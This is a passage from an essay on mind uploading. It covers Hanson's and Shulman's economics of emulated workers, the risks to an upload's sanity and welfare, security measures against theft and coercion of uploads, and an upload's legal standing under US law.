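The same would happen in professions where no upload has experience, because a copy could borrow money to train. Shulman adds that the price of hardware would rise. As long as a copy can earn more than its computer costs to rent, someone will make another. Each new copy adds to the demand for computers, which raises rents, and to the supply of workers, which lowers wages, until a worker earns just enough to keep running.

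Hanson expected total wealth to grow quickly. Biological people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer, but those who had only their wages would be in trouble, so he advised readers to diversify. If governments had to do something, he thought they should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying.

Hanson thought billions of copies of a few dozen people might do almost every job, because the first few uploads would have a proven record and more experience than later ones. These people would tend to value being alive even when life is hard, because others would refuse to copy themselves at such low wages. They would also have to be relaxed about deletion, much as we might be about forgetting a party after drinking too much.

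In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson extended this into a description of a whole society of emulations, which he calls "ems". All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust and advise each other. Most ems belong to a few hundred clans. Ems typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. Many are "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Biological humans live on their investments, far from the crowded em cities.

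*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a bleaker outcome of the same competition, in which uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to efficient specialised modules until nobody conscious is left.

At current prices, the contract lawyer's copies would be too expensive to hire. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 37,500 needed to run one copy cost $75,000 an hour. At three times natural speed, an hour of the copy's work would cost $25,000, while a human lawyer might charge $200. If computing halved in price every two years, the copy would match the human's price in about 14 years at triple speed, or 17 at natural speed.

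### Shulman's superorganisms

Hanson's ems are still individuals who compete with each other and pay rent. Shulman argues that groups of copies who didn't mind being deleted would do better. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony, and defines it by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves for shared goals.

The short-lived workers described above are one advantage of a superorganism. It could also teach a thousand copies of one member, each by a different method, then keep the best student and delete the rest. It could prevent members' loyalties from drifting by replacing each member, after a short shift, with a fresh copy from the same tested state. And it could limit its own numbers to keep wages up, without needing a court to stop members from making extra copies.

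His starkest example is a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but for a superorganism the losses would be much like the deletions of a normal working day, because it could replace the dead as soon as it had built more hardware.

Shulman doesn't think members of a group of copies would need a strange psychology to accept deletion for the group's sake. Someone who agrees with Parfit that continuity matters more than identity might accept it if a near-identical copy carried on, and a soldier who would die for their country once might do so a hundred million times. Competition would then help such groups spread, because if most emulations earned barely enough to run, a group with even a modest advantage could outbid everyone else for hardware.

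He sees one large benefit, which is that copies could help enforce treaties that nobody can enforce now. Two rival states, each staffed by copies of a different person, could send joint teams of inspectors everywhere and reset them to an earlier version after each shift so that they couldn't leak what they had seen. A dictatorship could use the same method to police every resident individually.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that contracts could serve most of the same purpose. A copy could agree before it existed that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. Farmers lived for centuries under harsher terms without sharing their landlords' values. He also pointed out that evolution and human organisations tend to achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as a team or a firm, but much less across a nation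 or the world.

His best objection is that copies are hard to merge. If one central mind sends out only short-lived copies, whatever they discover while adapting to their jobs is lost when they end. Copies that live longer keep what they learn, but their values diverge. So Shulman's model suits work that comes in short, separate pieces, such as inspection or answering routine questions, and Hanson's suits jobs that take years to master. An economy of uploads would presumably contain both, which makes a single superorganism running the world less likely than the paper suggests.

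### Motivation, regulation and new AI

Bryan Caplan, an economist who works with Hanson, was willing to grant him the technology but complained in Econlib (2016) that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* "simply isn't very rigorous". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Caplan as saying that he usually reacts to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

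The argument about wages needs only a few willing people, but there may be only a few people to choose from. If each scan costs a billion dollars, the first dozen uploads might be dying volunteers, and they might not include anyone who is both a superb lawyer and willing to wake up in debt and without a spouse. A copy might also change her mind after waking, and a million copies of her would probably have the same grievance at about the same time, which would make a strike unusually easy to organise. Hanson's argument assumes that there are too many willing uploads for them to collude to keep wages high, but he also expected some families of copies to decide jointly how many of themselves to create. A family with a rare skill could therefore stay well paid, and wages would fall to the cost of hardware only where several families competed.

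Governments could restrict copying. Hanson and Shulman doubt that this would last, because a country that allowed copying could grow so fast that others would have to follow or be overpowered. Shulman cites models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks. But an economy couldn't double that quickly while each new worker needed 50 megawatts and tens of thousands of chips, and a colony of uploads with those needs would be hard to hide. So regulation looks quite practical at first, but it becomes harder as the hardware gets cheaper.

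Competition from new AI is a more serious problem for Hanson's forecast. His essay's title begins with "if", and its argument requires that human minds still be the only source of general intelligence when uploads arrive. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that AI researchers he had asked thought their field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in 20 years, which implied another two to four centuries. Progress since then has been far faster. The 37,500 chips that could run one emulated lawyer could instead run 2,300 to 4,700 copies of a large language model, at 8 to 16 chips each, and nobody would have to offer those copies a life worth living to get them to work.

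In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that computers of the time might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer.

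## Keeping an uploaded person sane and well

An upload could wake up with all the right memories and still become confused or miserable, or change so much over a few years that it seemed like a different person to its family. The most likely causes are wrong update rules or missing brain chemicals, a missing or crude body, isolation from running much faster than other people, knowing that it is a copy, and centuries of accumulated memory. Because no upload exists, the best evidence comes from people whose situation resembles an upload's in one respect but differs in many others.

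### Wrong rules and missing chemicals

Slightly wrong update rules would probably make an upload drift away from the person it started as, much as years on a drug can change a patient. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. In a survey of 3,090 patients, 17 percent of those taking these drugs had a compulsion such as gambling, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7 percent of those who weren't. Such patients still know who they are and remember their recent past, so a test of private memories would miss the problem.

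When a drug affects a living brain, the brain partly compensates, and doctors can lower the dose. An emulation, however, could lack a whole chemical system from the start, since Zanichelli and colleagues say that models still largely omit neuromodulation. Mice bred to make no dopamine hardly move, and they starve next to their food unless researchers give them a dopamine substitute. Errors in an emulation's rules might also produce patterns of activity that are impossible in a living brain, and nobody knows what those would feel like.

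### Living without a normal body

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small, lit room wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many saw things that weren't there. Expectation may explain some of these effects. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe later put 20 students in an ordinary room for four hours, and the ten who received a "panic button" and a release form to sign had more symptoms than the other ten. But an emulation with no sensory input would be far more deprived than the McGill students, who could still feel the bed.

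The evidence on losing movement is more encouraging. People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, are awake and can think, but most can move only their eyes and eyelids. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 of them, in which 72 percent said they were happy and 7 percent wished for euthanasia. Only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. When another team surveyed 39 patients again after six years, nearly 75 percent reported a stable or better quality of life.

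Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that carers tend to rate patients' lives lower than the patients do. Depending on the study, 27 to 68 percent of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia. Most of the studies covered people who had been stable for over two years, so they provide little evidence about the first months of the condition. The studies also left out anyone who couldn't communicate, and 28 of the 67 patients in the six-year study were missing from its second survey.

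An upload without a body would have lost much more than these patients, who keep their senses, their heartbeat and their hormones. It might also feel a phantom body. Between 60 and 80 percent of amputees feel pain in the missing limb, apparently because the brain still expects signals from it. Fairly crude substitutes for those signals can sometimes help. In a trial that 18 leg amputees completed, all six who watched a mirror image of their intact foot moving had less pain after four weeks, but only one of the six whose mirror was covered did. Later trials have had mixed results. An upload's developers would have an advantage over doctors, because they could send the missing signals straight to the simulated neurons.

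Virtual reality gives some idea of what a poor simulated world does to people. Verena Biener and colleagues had 16 volunteers work in a headset for a full working week. The volunteers reported more frustration, anxiety and eye strain than in a normal week, and two others dropped out on the first day. Much of this would not apply to an upload, which would wear no heavy headset and need not feel a conflict between its eyes and inner ear.

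An uploaded person could take a while to get used to a crude body. Speech often sounds robotic to people who have just received a cochlear implant, but many understand it well after some months.

### Whether a mind needs its own body

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a brain without its body isn't a working mind. The brain adjusts the heart, breathing and hormones, and those change the brain's activity, often within seconds. People also think partly by acting, for instance by moving their eyes to find out what they are looking at. On this view, the mind is a process that runs through the whole body and its surroundings, so a brain scan captures only part of it.

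The philosophers Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson develop this objection by asking what it would take to keep a brain thinking normally in a vat. The vat would have to supply blood with the right chemistry, react to everything the brain did, and send back suitable signals. They argue that a vat that did all this would be a substitute body.

Defenders of uploading can accept all of this and simulate a body too. A neuron responds to the spikes and chemicals that reach it, so if a virtual heart and gut supply the same ones, the brain should work as before. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* assumes that an emulated brain would need an emulated body and environment.

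This seems a good reply to the claim that minds need something that behaves like a body, though providing one would be a large engineering job. A brain scan doesn't record the hundreds of millions of neurons in the gut, so technicians would have to scan those separately or use a generic version. The reply doesn't work against the claim that minds need a living body. That claim is the biological view of consciousness discussed earlier, and a sceptic who holds it would reject even a perfect emulation. Human evidence can't settle whether minds need a body. People with high spinal injuries lose most feeling below the neck and remain themselves, but hormones still reach their brains through the blood.

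### Isolation, copies and very long lives

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 23 hours a day in a cell. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, reviewed studies of people confined as a punishment. In the largest, which covered 134,188 people in New York's jails, the odds of self-harm were about ten times as high among those sent to solitary. Some of that gap may exist because prisoners with mental disorders are more likely to be sent there. An earlier meta-analysis of confinement for administrative reasons found more anxiety but no effect on self-harm, psychosis or thinking.

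An upload could be alone for much longer than a prisoner in solitary confinement, though it need not have a bare cell or hostile guards. At 1,000 times natural speed, 90 days of solitary confinement would take a little over two hours of calendar time. Isolation is probably the easiest of the dangers to avoid, since the operator could slow the upload down or give it companions running at the same speed. According to io9, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has raised the idea of "time-rate rights", which might let an emulation insist on running in real time.

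Nothing in medicine closely resembles waking up as a copy. How an upload reacted would depend largely on what the person believed about uploading beforehand, because the scan would copy that belief. Someone who thought uploading was death, as about half of philosophers do, would wake up believing that the person they remember being was dead. Developers could at least ask volunteers about this before scanning them. Hiding the truth from an upload would only postpone the shock, and it would make any consent the upload gave in the meantime worthless.

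The longest human life on record lasted 122 years. An upload scanned at 45 and run at 1,000 times natural speed would pass that age after four weeks. In their story about Emma, the emulation blended from many brains, Bradley and Saad suppose that her performance drops sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. This is an assumption they take from Hanson, not a finding. Ordinary ageing is a poor guide to the effects of long experience alone, because it also involves dying cells, which an upload need not have.

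An upload seems more likely to forget too much than to remember too much. Artificial neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new, and a brain with a fixed number of neurons might do the same over several centuries. The upload could forget the spouse and children it had uploaded itself to stay with, even if it remained cheerful. Remembering too much can also be a problem. A few people can recall almost every day since childhood, and the first one researchers studied found it exhausting.

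### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Nobody can yet prove whether software suffers. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy: people should treat an emulated animal as they would the real one unless they have evidence that the two differ. He writes, in a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is just as cruel.

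In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that if an emulation's electrical activity looked nothing like the original animal's, it would probably not be a close copy. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation wasn't conscious, though he finds that case more worrying.

The principle works best for accurate emulations, which will arrive last. An early mouse emulation with half its chemistry missing would not match any mouse that has ever lived, so it isn't clear which animal it should be treated like. Its activity would look abnormal, which counts against consciousness under Sandberg's test, but abnormal brains can suffer too.

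Sandberg also suggests virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would be more precise than any drug. Bradley and Saad object that an emulation developed from the start with a disabled pain centre would probably function badly. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves severely, but that matters less in a virtual world where a burn can't damage anything. A stronger objection is that removing pain would not remove fear, grief or boredom.

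Sandberg's main worry about emulating humans is the failures. He expects flawed early scans to produce brain-damaged emulations whom researchers would have a duty to look after. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as saying this could leave many emulation "patients" who use up resources with no realistic prospect of a cure. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would avoid the problem by not creating conscious software. He compares creating it to engineering infants with mental disabilities in order to study them.

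Researchers would still have the original scan and could run it again with a better model, so a cure might be closer than Sandberg fears. But this would create a second, healthier upload without helping the first, who might have lived for months in confusion and made friends among the staff.

### Agreeing to something nobody has experienced

Sandberg told Live Science that scanning a living person would resemble assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Volunteers couldn't learn from anyone else what to expect, and their own guesses might be poor. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that intuition gives little insight into life after such an injury, citing locked-in patients who turned out happier than outsiders imagined. Enthusiastic volunteers could just as easily overestimate how happy their uploads would be.

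It is also unclear whose consent counts. If the upload is the same person, the volunteer has agreed on their own behalf, as patients do before surgery, but if it is a new person, it has not consented. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that emulations can't accept or refuse the extreme dependence on others that comes with being created. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would have to fulfil a contract that the original person signed.

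Researchers could avoid the dispute by treating the volunteer's signature as permission only to wake the upload, and asking the upload about everything after that. This wouldn't work with a frozen emulation, because it could never consider how it had felt over a whole day.

### Before and during the first runs

Animal trials would come first. A mouse lives for about two years, so researchers could watch an emulated one for a whole lifetime, looking for slow changes in how it ate, slept and reacted to stress. But a mouse couldn't tell them if the world felt unreal. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes laboratory rats and mice, and the law might not protect emulated ones either.

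The first human runs should be short, at natural speed, and in the company of someone the upload knows. A few minutes would be enough to find gross faults such as seizures or blindness, but not the slow effects of wrong update rules. Short runs could also make an upload's prospects look too bleak. Locked-in patients tend to feel better the longer they have lived with their condition, so an upload that is desperate on its first day might adapt by its second year.

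Researchers could look for distress directly in the model during each run, since they can inspect every simulated neuron and stress hormone. Bradley and Saad discuss monitoring an emulation for states that correspond to suffering in humans and keeping it out of those states. They warn that an emulation might enter states unlike any human's, and that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

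Existing measures are also narrow. Tor Wager and colleagues found a pattern in brain scans that separates painful heat from harmless warmth with about 94 percent accuracy, but it wasn't designed to detect despair. A monitor that checked once a minute with a 6 percent false-alarm rate would interrupt a contented upload three or four times an hour.

False alarms would do little harm if the monitor's only response was to pause the upload, because the upload wouldn't notice. A pause also gives researchers time to work out what is wrong, and it is inexpensive because a stored upload needs no processors. But an upload paused for ten years while researchers looked for a cure would wake to find its children ten years older and its parents perhaps dead.

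### Restoring, editing and the right to stop

If the researchers pause the emulation and find no quick fix, they could restore a state saved before the trouble began. The person would lose everything since then, which Sandberg described to Live Science as a kind of partial death. Losing a bad afternoon might be a relief, but an upload running much faster than real time could lose years, including new friendships, when restored from the previous day's backup. The restore would also erase whatever the person had learned about coping, so the same trouble would probably return unless the researchers changed something else.

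Editing would let the person keep those years. Researchers might turn down an overactive fear response or correct a faulty learning rule. But memories seem to share synapses, so editing one could damage others. Removing a person's grief might also make them care less about whoever they were grieving for. It would be hard to tell whether an edit had worked, because only the edited person could say, and the edit might have changed their judgement.

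A brain stimulator let a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease move but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the stimulator off, he was rational but bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An upload could likewise decide before an edit, try the edit for a week and then decide again. To go back, it would have to lose the memory of that week or accept a further edit.

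An upload that asked to stop might want a rest, or might want never to be run again, which would mean deleting the scan and every backup. Operators shouldn't assume that a contented upload would want to be restarted after a crash. In the survey of 65 locked-in patients, most of whom were happy, 58 percent said they would not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

Yoshiki and colleagues recommend giving locked-in patients enough time and information before they make such decisions, because people adapt. Pausing an upload wouldn't give it time to adapt, so it would have to live through the waiting period, possibly in great distress. A fair rule might be to pause the upload at its first request and delete it only if it repeated the request over a period that the volunteer had chosen before the scan. That period could end early if the distress was severe and untreatable.

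*Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that no longer saw any value in the project. Such an emulation would have refused to work but wouldn't have asked to die. At the prices used earlier, keeping it running would cost the project $75,000 an hour, so the volunteer would be wise to find out before the scan who had agreed to pay for that.

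## Protecting uploaded people from theft, coercion and torture

An upload's right to stop protects it only if the people running its computer respect that right. A kidnapper could copy an upload and keep it running indefinitely, whereas a biological victim can't be duplicated and will eventually die. Sandberg's 2014 paper on the ethics of emulations says, in effect, that computer security is personal security for an emulation.

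### Who controls an upload

| Who | What they hold | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware owner | the chips, the power supply and perhaps the backups | switch the upload off, copy its memory, sell the machines to someone worse |
| Software operator | the running program and everything the upload sees and hears | pause, edit or replay it, or fake a lawyer, a relative or the date |
| State | legal power over the owner and the operator | demand a copy for questioning, or forbid deletion |
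| Thief | a stolen copy and enough hardware to run it | everything the operator could do, with no contract or reputation to protect |

Some powers over an upload have human equivalents, such as prison and sedation, but copying does not. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so the upload would feel nothing, and a careful thief could also alter the access logs to hide the theft. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* quotes a writer called Seel: "The moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control."

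Copying would also make coercion far more effective. Suppose an interrogator wants an upload's password, and each approach (a threat, a bribe, a forged message from her husband) has a 2 percent chance of working. If the interrogator tries a different approach on each of 100 copies, and the chances are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one works. An interrogator who instead needs the original to sign something can then delete the copies and use the successful approach on her. She won't be wary, because she won't remember the failed attempts. If the software is deterministic and she starts from the same state as the copy, the approach is certain to work again.

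If 100 copies of a stolen upload run at 1,000 times natural speed for one day, they live through a total of about 274 years. Nobody could do this with today's chips. Even one copy at natural speed would need tens of thousands of them, so states and large companies would be the first able to abuse a stolen upload.

How long that lasts depends on which technology arrives last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one becomes possible. If computing power is the last obstacle, the money could run one at most. If scanning or neuroscience is last, computers may be so cheap by then that it could run billions in the more extreme scenarios. Sandberg says the model consists largely of his own guesses, but it seems right that the order matters.

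Far more people want cheap labour than want to torture strangers. Bradley and Saad point out that companies could easily mass-produce emulations as cheap workers, which is also the premise of the short story "Lena". New AI would probably be cheaper, as the comparison with the contract lawyer showed, which weakens this motive but doesn't reduce the risk of interrogation, revenge or cruelty.

### Locks, encryption and split keys

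The closest existing problem is "brainjacking", in which a hacker takes over someone's brain implant. Gizmodo lists encryption and network security among the proposed defences. Very little work exists on protecting emulations themselves. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* assumes that ordinary principles of computer security will apply to emulations, but concedes that nobody knows what an emulation would look like.

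One such principle is to lock the data inside the hardware. In confidential computing, a processor keeps a secret key that never leaves it, and decrypts data only inside a protected area. It also signs a statement of which software it is running, so an upload's family could check the software remotely before releasing the upload's data. In one benchmark on Nvidia's H100, confidential computing slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. An emulation would probably slow down more, because most of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the chip, and an emulation has to send spikes between thousands of chips.

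The weakness is that the hardware's owner has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to monitor the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips and could then fake the signed statements. Chip makers generally say that their products aren't meant to withstand this kind of physical attack, but it is one of the attacks that matter most for an upload.

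Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it typically slows the work by a factor of 10,000 or more. It would also rule out event-driven software, because the choice of which synapses to skip would reveal something about the upload's thoughts. The computer would therefore have to update every synapse at every step. Doing that in real time takes about 209,000 H100s without encryption and about 2 billion with it, some 50 times the world's stock. On the 37,500 chips that could hold one emulation, each subjective second would take more than 15 hours, even ignoring the extra memory that encrypted data needs.

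Even perfect encryption wouldn't stop a host from copying an uploaded person's encrypted file and running it again from an earlier state. Preventing that requires a counter that the host can't turn back, which means trusting the hardware that keeps the count.

A stored upload is easier to protect, because its owner can divide the key among several people. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key *s* is hidden in a curve with random coefficients *a* and *b*:

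*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Five holders, say a sister, a lawyer, a court, the host and a charity, each get one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*, the curve's value at *x* = 0. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, so two points reveal nothing about *s*.

Three dishonest holders could still collude, and careless holders could lose so many shares that the person can't be recovered. If each holder has a 1 percent chance per year of losing their share, and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance that at least three remain after a century is only about one in four. The scheme also stops protecting the upload once it is running, because the machine then contains everything a thief needs.

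### Watching the host

An independent monitor could log every time an emulation is started, copied, edited or run at a different speed, and check the log against the host's electricity bill to detect unlogged runs. This would work well for early emulations, since a host could hardly hide a 50-megawatt power draw. But the monitor would miss a stolen copy running on machines it didn't know about.

Inspectors could visit an upload and ask how it was. But an upload running at 1,000 times natural speed would experience about 83 years between monthly visits, and an operator could restore a cheerful version from a backup just before the inspector arrived. Inspections would therefore have to be frequent or unannounced, the upload would have to be slowed down between them, and inspectors would need to read the logs as well as talk to the upload.

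A law against unauthorised copies would deter companies with assets to lose. Since copying leaves so little trace, the law should probably punish possessing or running a copy as well as making one. The law would be much less effective against a foreign intelligence service, and no court could verify that a thief had deleted every copy. Chomanski argues that the vulnerability of emulations depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics. The technical defences support that view, because nearly all of them depend on someone honest outside the machine.

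### A brain that can't object yet

Most of these defences don't protect someone whose brain is in storage, because anyone with the preserved brain and a good enough scanner could read it without a password.

| Defence | Preserved brain | Stored scan | Running upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked hardware | no help | good | good until someone attacks the chip |
| Computing on encrypted data | no help | not needed | far too slow |
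| Split keys | no help | strong | only before start-up |
| Monitored hosting | guards and an inventory | access logs | logs of runs and edits |
| Inspection | can confirm that the brain is intact | can't rule out copies | useful if frequent |
| Law against unauthorised copies | only if it also covers scanning | deters some | deters some |
| Wishes written in advance | the only way to object | the only way to object | the upload can speak, if anyone listens |

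A preserved brain is harder to steal unnoticed than a file. A thief would have to remove the brain and destroy it to scan it, so the theft would leave an empty container. Scanning would also take an industrial plant, at least with methods like today's.

The greater danger is that the custodians change. McKenzie and colleagues asked the 22 practitioners in their survey how likely it was that failure of the storage organisation would make revival impossible for someone who died within the next month. The average answer was 33 percent. Some respondents also mentioned that a government might seize an organisation's assets, which could include its records and perhaps control of the brains.

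Some cryonicists want their original tissue repaired and don't want to be emulated. Fight Aging!'s *A Copy of the Self* (2016) warns that their only defence is to ask in advance. In their 2024 paper on brain preservation, McKenzie and colleagues also say that people can record how and when they would want to be restored, and that future restorers should be highly regulated. A careful person might ask to be run at natural speed, not to be copied without consent, and to have a way to end their own life. These requests all rely on strangers obeying an old document. An instruction to destroy the brain if the preservation organisation fails would rely on people nearer in time, but would rule out rescue by another organisation.

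### Whether open development would be safer

Security also affects how researchers should develop emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can generally keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal.

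They apply the same test to openness. Publishing the methods and software should make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". A thief with a stolen scan still needs software to run it, and open development would supply that for free. If the computers were secure, there would be few stolen scans to run, and openness would let outsiders look for flaws in the code and prevent any single group from having the only working version.

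Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards thinking that people can secure computers, and so tentatively favour open research. There is some evidence that computers can be secured. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, seL4, does what its specification says. But that core had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof assumes that the hardware, which TEE.fail attacks, works as intended. On current evidence, people can secure a small program against a remote hacker much better than a data centre against its owner.

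Researchers could publish the emulation software and keep human scans under split keys, much as cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep their keys secret. This would give up some openness, since outsiders couldn't check results from human brains, but the software by itself contains no one who could suffer if it leaked.

### Whether the risk outweighs the benefits

Even a dying person has something to lose if the upload might be miserable, as discussed under Agar's wager. Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, turns this worry into an argument against preservation that he calls the Trap Objection. A person is in a trap if their life has permanently stopped being worth living and they can no longer choose to end it. Preservation, unlike ordinary death, carries some risk of waking up in a trap.

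In Story's worst example, a technology company owns a virtual world whose inhabitants earn it money, so it doesn't let them die. The world runs at 1,000 times natural speed for 50 years, and a depressed upload lives through 50,000 years of misery. The good life used earlier lasts 1,000 years. If a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, the gamble is worth taking only if the good outcome is more than 50 times as likely as the bad one. If a bad year is ten times as bad, the good outcome has to be more than 500 times as likely.

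A defender can reply that a kind host could just as easily provide 50,000 good years, which would bring the first ratio back to one. The objection then depends on whether the worst experiences are worse than the best are good. This reply only partly works, because most people would probably refuse to endure an hour of the worst torture to get an hour of the greatest pleasure.

McKenzie and colleagues answer in the 2024 paper that trapping or abusing revived people would require society to collapse or civil rights to regress dramatically. That would threaten everyone alive at the time, so they argue that the fear would count against any form of life extension. This is a reasonable answer to fears of an abusive state or an openly abusive company, but it doesn't address theft. Even in an otherwise decent society, a thief would need only one stolen copy and a private computer. An uploaded person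 could also suffer more under a tyranny than a biological person, because the state could imprison a hundred copies at once and keep them running indefinitely.

In 1967 the cryonics advocates Henderson and Ettinger asked what parent would hesitate to save a child's life because the child "*might* later be unhappy" (reproduced in *Cryonics in the Courtroom*). Ordinary unhappiness is a poor reason to let someone die. But parents sometimes agree to stop treatment that would only prolong a child's agony, and that case is closer to what Story has in mind.

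An upload with a reliable off switch wouldn't be in a trap by Story's definition. But the switch would stop only the copy that used it, and a thief would remove the switch first.

Believing that the upload would be someone else doesn't help much either, because you would still be helping to create a person who might be tortured. Nobody has a credible estimate of how likely any of this is. The argument seems stronger against making scans before anyone can secure them than against preserving brains, because a custodian can still destroy a preserved brain but can't recall a stolen file.

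### Whether the fear puts people off

Advocates of preservation take the danger seriously. Tena Thau argues in *Cryonics for all?* (2020) that governments might have good reason to promote cryonics, and considers the most serious objection to be that whoever revives people might make them suffer. In the practitioner survey, McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of having your mind run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart. They add that this may be more worrying for people who think the upload would be them, a view that 16 of the 22 respondents at least leaned towards. The survey didn't ask how likely respondents thought mistreatment was.

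In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, Max Marty asked cryonicists to imagine being revived in their own bodies and learning that copies of their minds were doing menial work, such as running space probes. Among those who found this plausible, a third were very bothered. The survey's 244 respondents came largely from online cryonics communities, according to Cryonics Society's *An Overview of the 2020 Cryosphere Cryonics Survey*, so it mostly missed people already put off by the idea.

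Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, questioned 1,478 people recruited through Craigslist. Only 7 percent gave distrust of the providers as a reason for not having signed up for cryopreservation, while 39 percent said it was too expensive. But 44 percent said they would be much more likely to sign up if they could specify the conditions of their revival, compared with 37 percent if the price matched that of cremation. Some may have been thinking of abuse, and others of waking up old or alone. The most common worry was that their loved ones wouldn't be there.

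In a 2021 survey, 2,241 readers of one blog chose their strongest reason against preservation. About 15 percent picked being revived in an unfavourable condition or state, which ranked third behind weak scientific evidence and cost. Of those asked to list every strong reason, 58 percent included it. The wording covers brain damage as well as cruelty, so the share who refuse because they fear torture must be smaller. People with this worry tended to say they would be much more interested if their closest friends and relatives signed up. That would give them company in the future but little protection from theft.

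## Legal standing after uploading, and who gets to upload first

Most defences against theft and abuse need someone who can own property, sign contracts and sue. Existing law might not let an upload do any of these things. Ruth, an invented example, is a 62-year-old novelist in Oregon with terminal cancer. She has a husband, Paul, a house and savings worth $600,000, debts of $150,000, a contract for an unfinished novel, and two years left of a sentence for tax fraud, which a court lets her serve at home. A company preserves her brain, scans it years later and starts an upload with all her memories. The example assumes that the upload is conscious and the law hasn't changed since 2026.

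### How Ruth dies

In law, Ruth dies before the uploading starts. Most US states have adopted some form of the *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a model law from 1980. Under it, a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Neither test depends on memory or personality. Even a perfect upload wouldn't change Ruth's legal status, because it would run on chips and her own organs would never restart. If doctors repaired and revived someone's original brain, as some cryonicists hope, that person would have a better case for being legally alive, since the loss would turn out to have been reversible.

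The timing is more awkward because preservation has to begin within minutes, when doctors might still be able to restart the heart, so the loss may not be irreversible yet. The Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft revision, offered "permanent" as an alternative to "irreversible". Doctors usually take "permanent" to mean that the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it, which fits Ruth's case. The commission paused the revision later that year. If someone disputes the time of death, the 1980 act's drafters expected a court to settle it with expert testimony.

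If Ruth's doctors follow Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, their actions don't count as homicide or assisted suicide. Two of them must confirm that she is competent and likely to die within six months, and she must take the drug herself. But there is no exception for preservation, as *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* explains, so a surgeon who connected the pumps while her heart was beating could face a homicide charge. Her consent would probably be no defence. The upload's testimony that she was alive and grateful wouldn't help much either, because the jury would be deciding whether a body had died. A healthy 40-year-old couldn't use the act, and destructively scanning their brain would almost certainly be a crime in every state.

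Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports that Nectome's volunteers in Oregon would have to donate their bodies and brains for research. The donation would help protect the surgeons, but it seems to give the company, rather than Paul, control of the brain and perhaps of anything read from it.

### What the upload keeps

Ruth's executor pays the $150,000 she owed, and Paul inherits the other $450,000. When the upload wakes up, she has no money or debts and is not married. She could ask a court to declare that she is still Ruth, but she would then get her liabilities back as well.

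| | If Ruth is dead | If the upload is Ruth | If a second copy starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and savings | Paul's | she can try to reclaim them | two people claim one house |
| Debts | paid, or lost if the estate runs out | she owes whatever the estate didn't pay | both may owe the same money |
| Marriage | over | perhaps still valid, even if Paul has remarried | Paul may have two wives |
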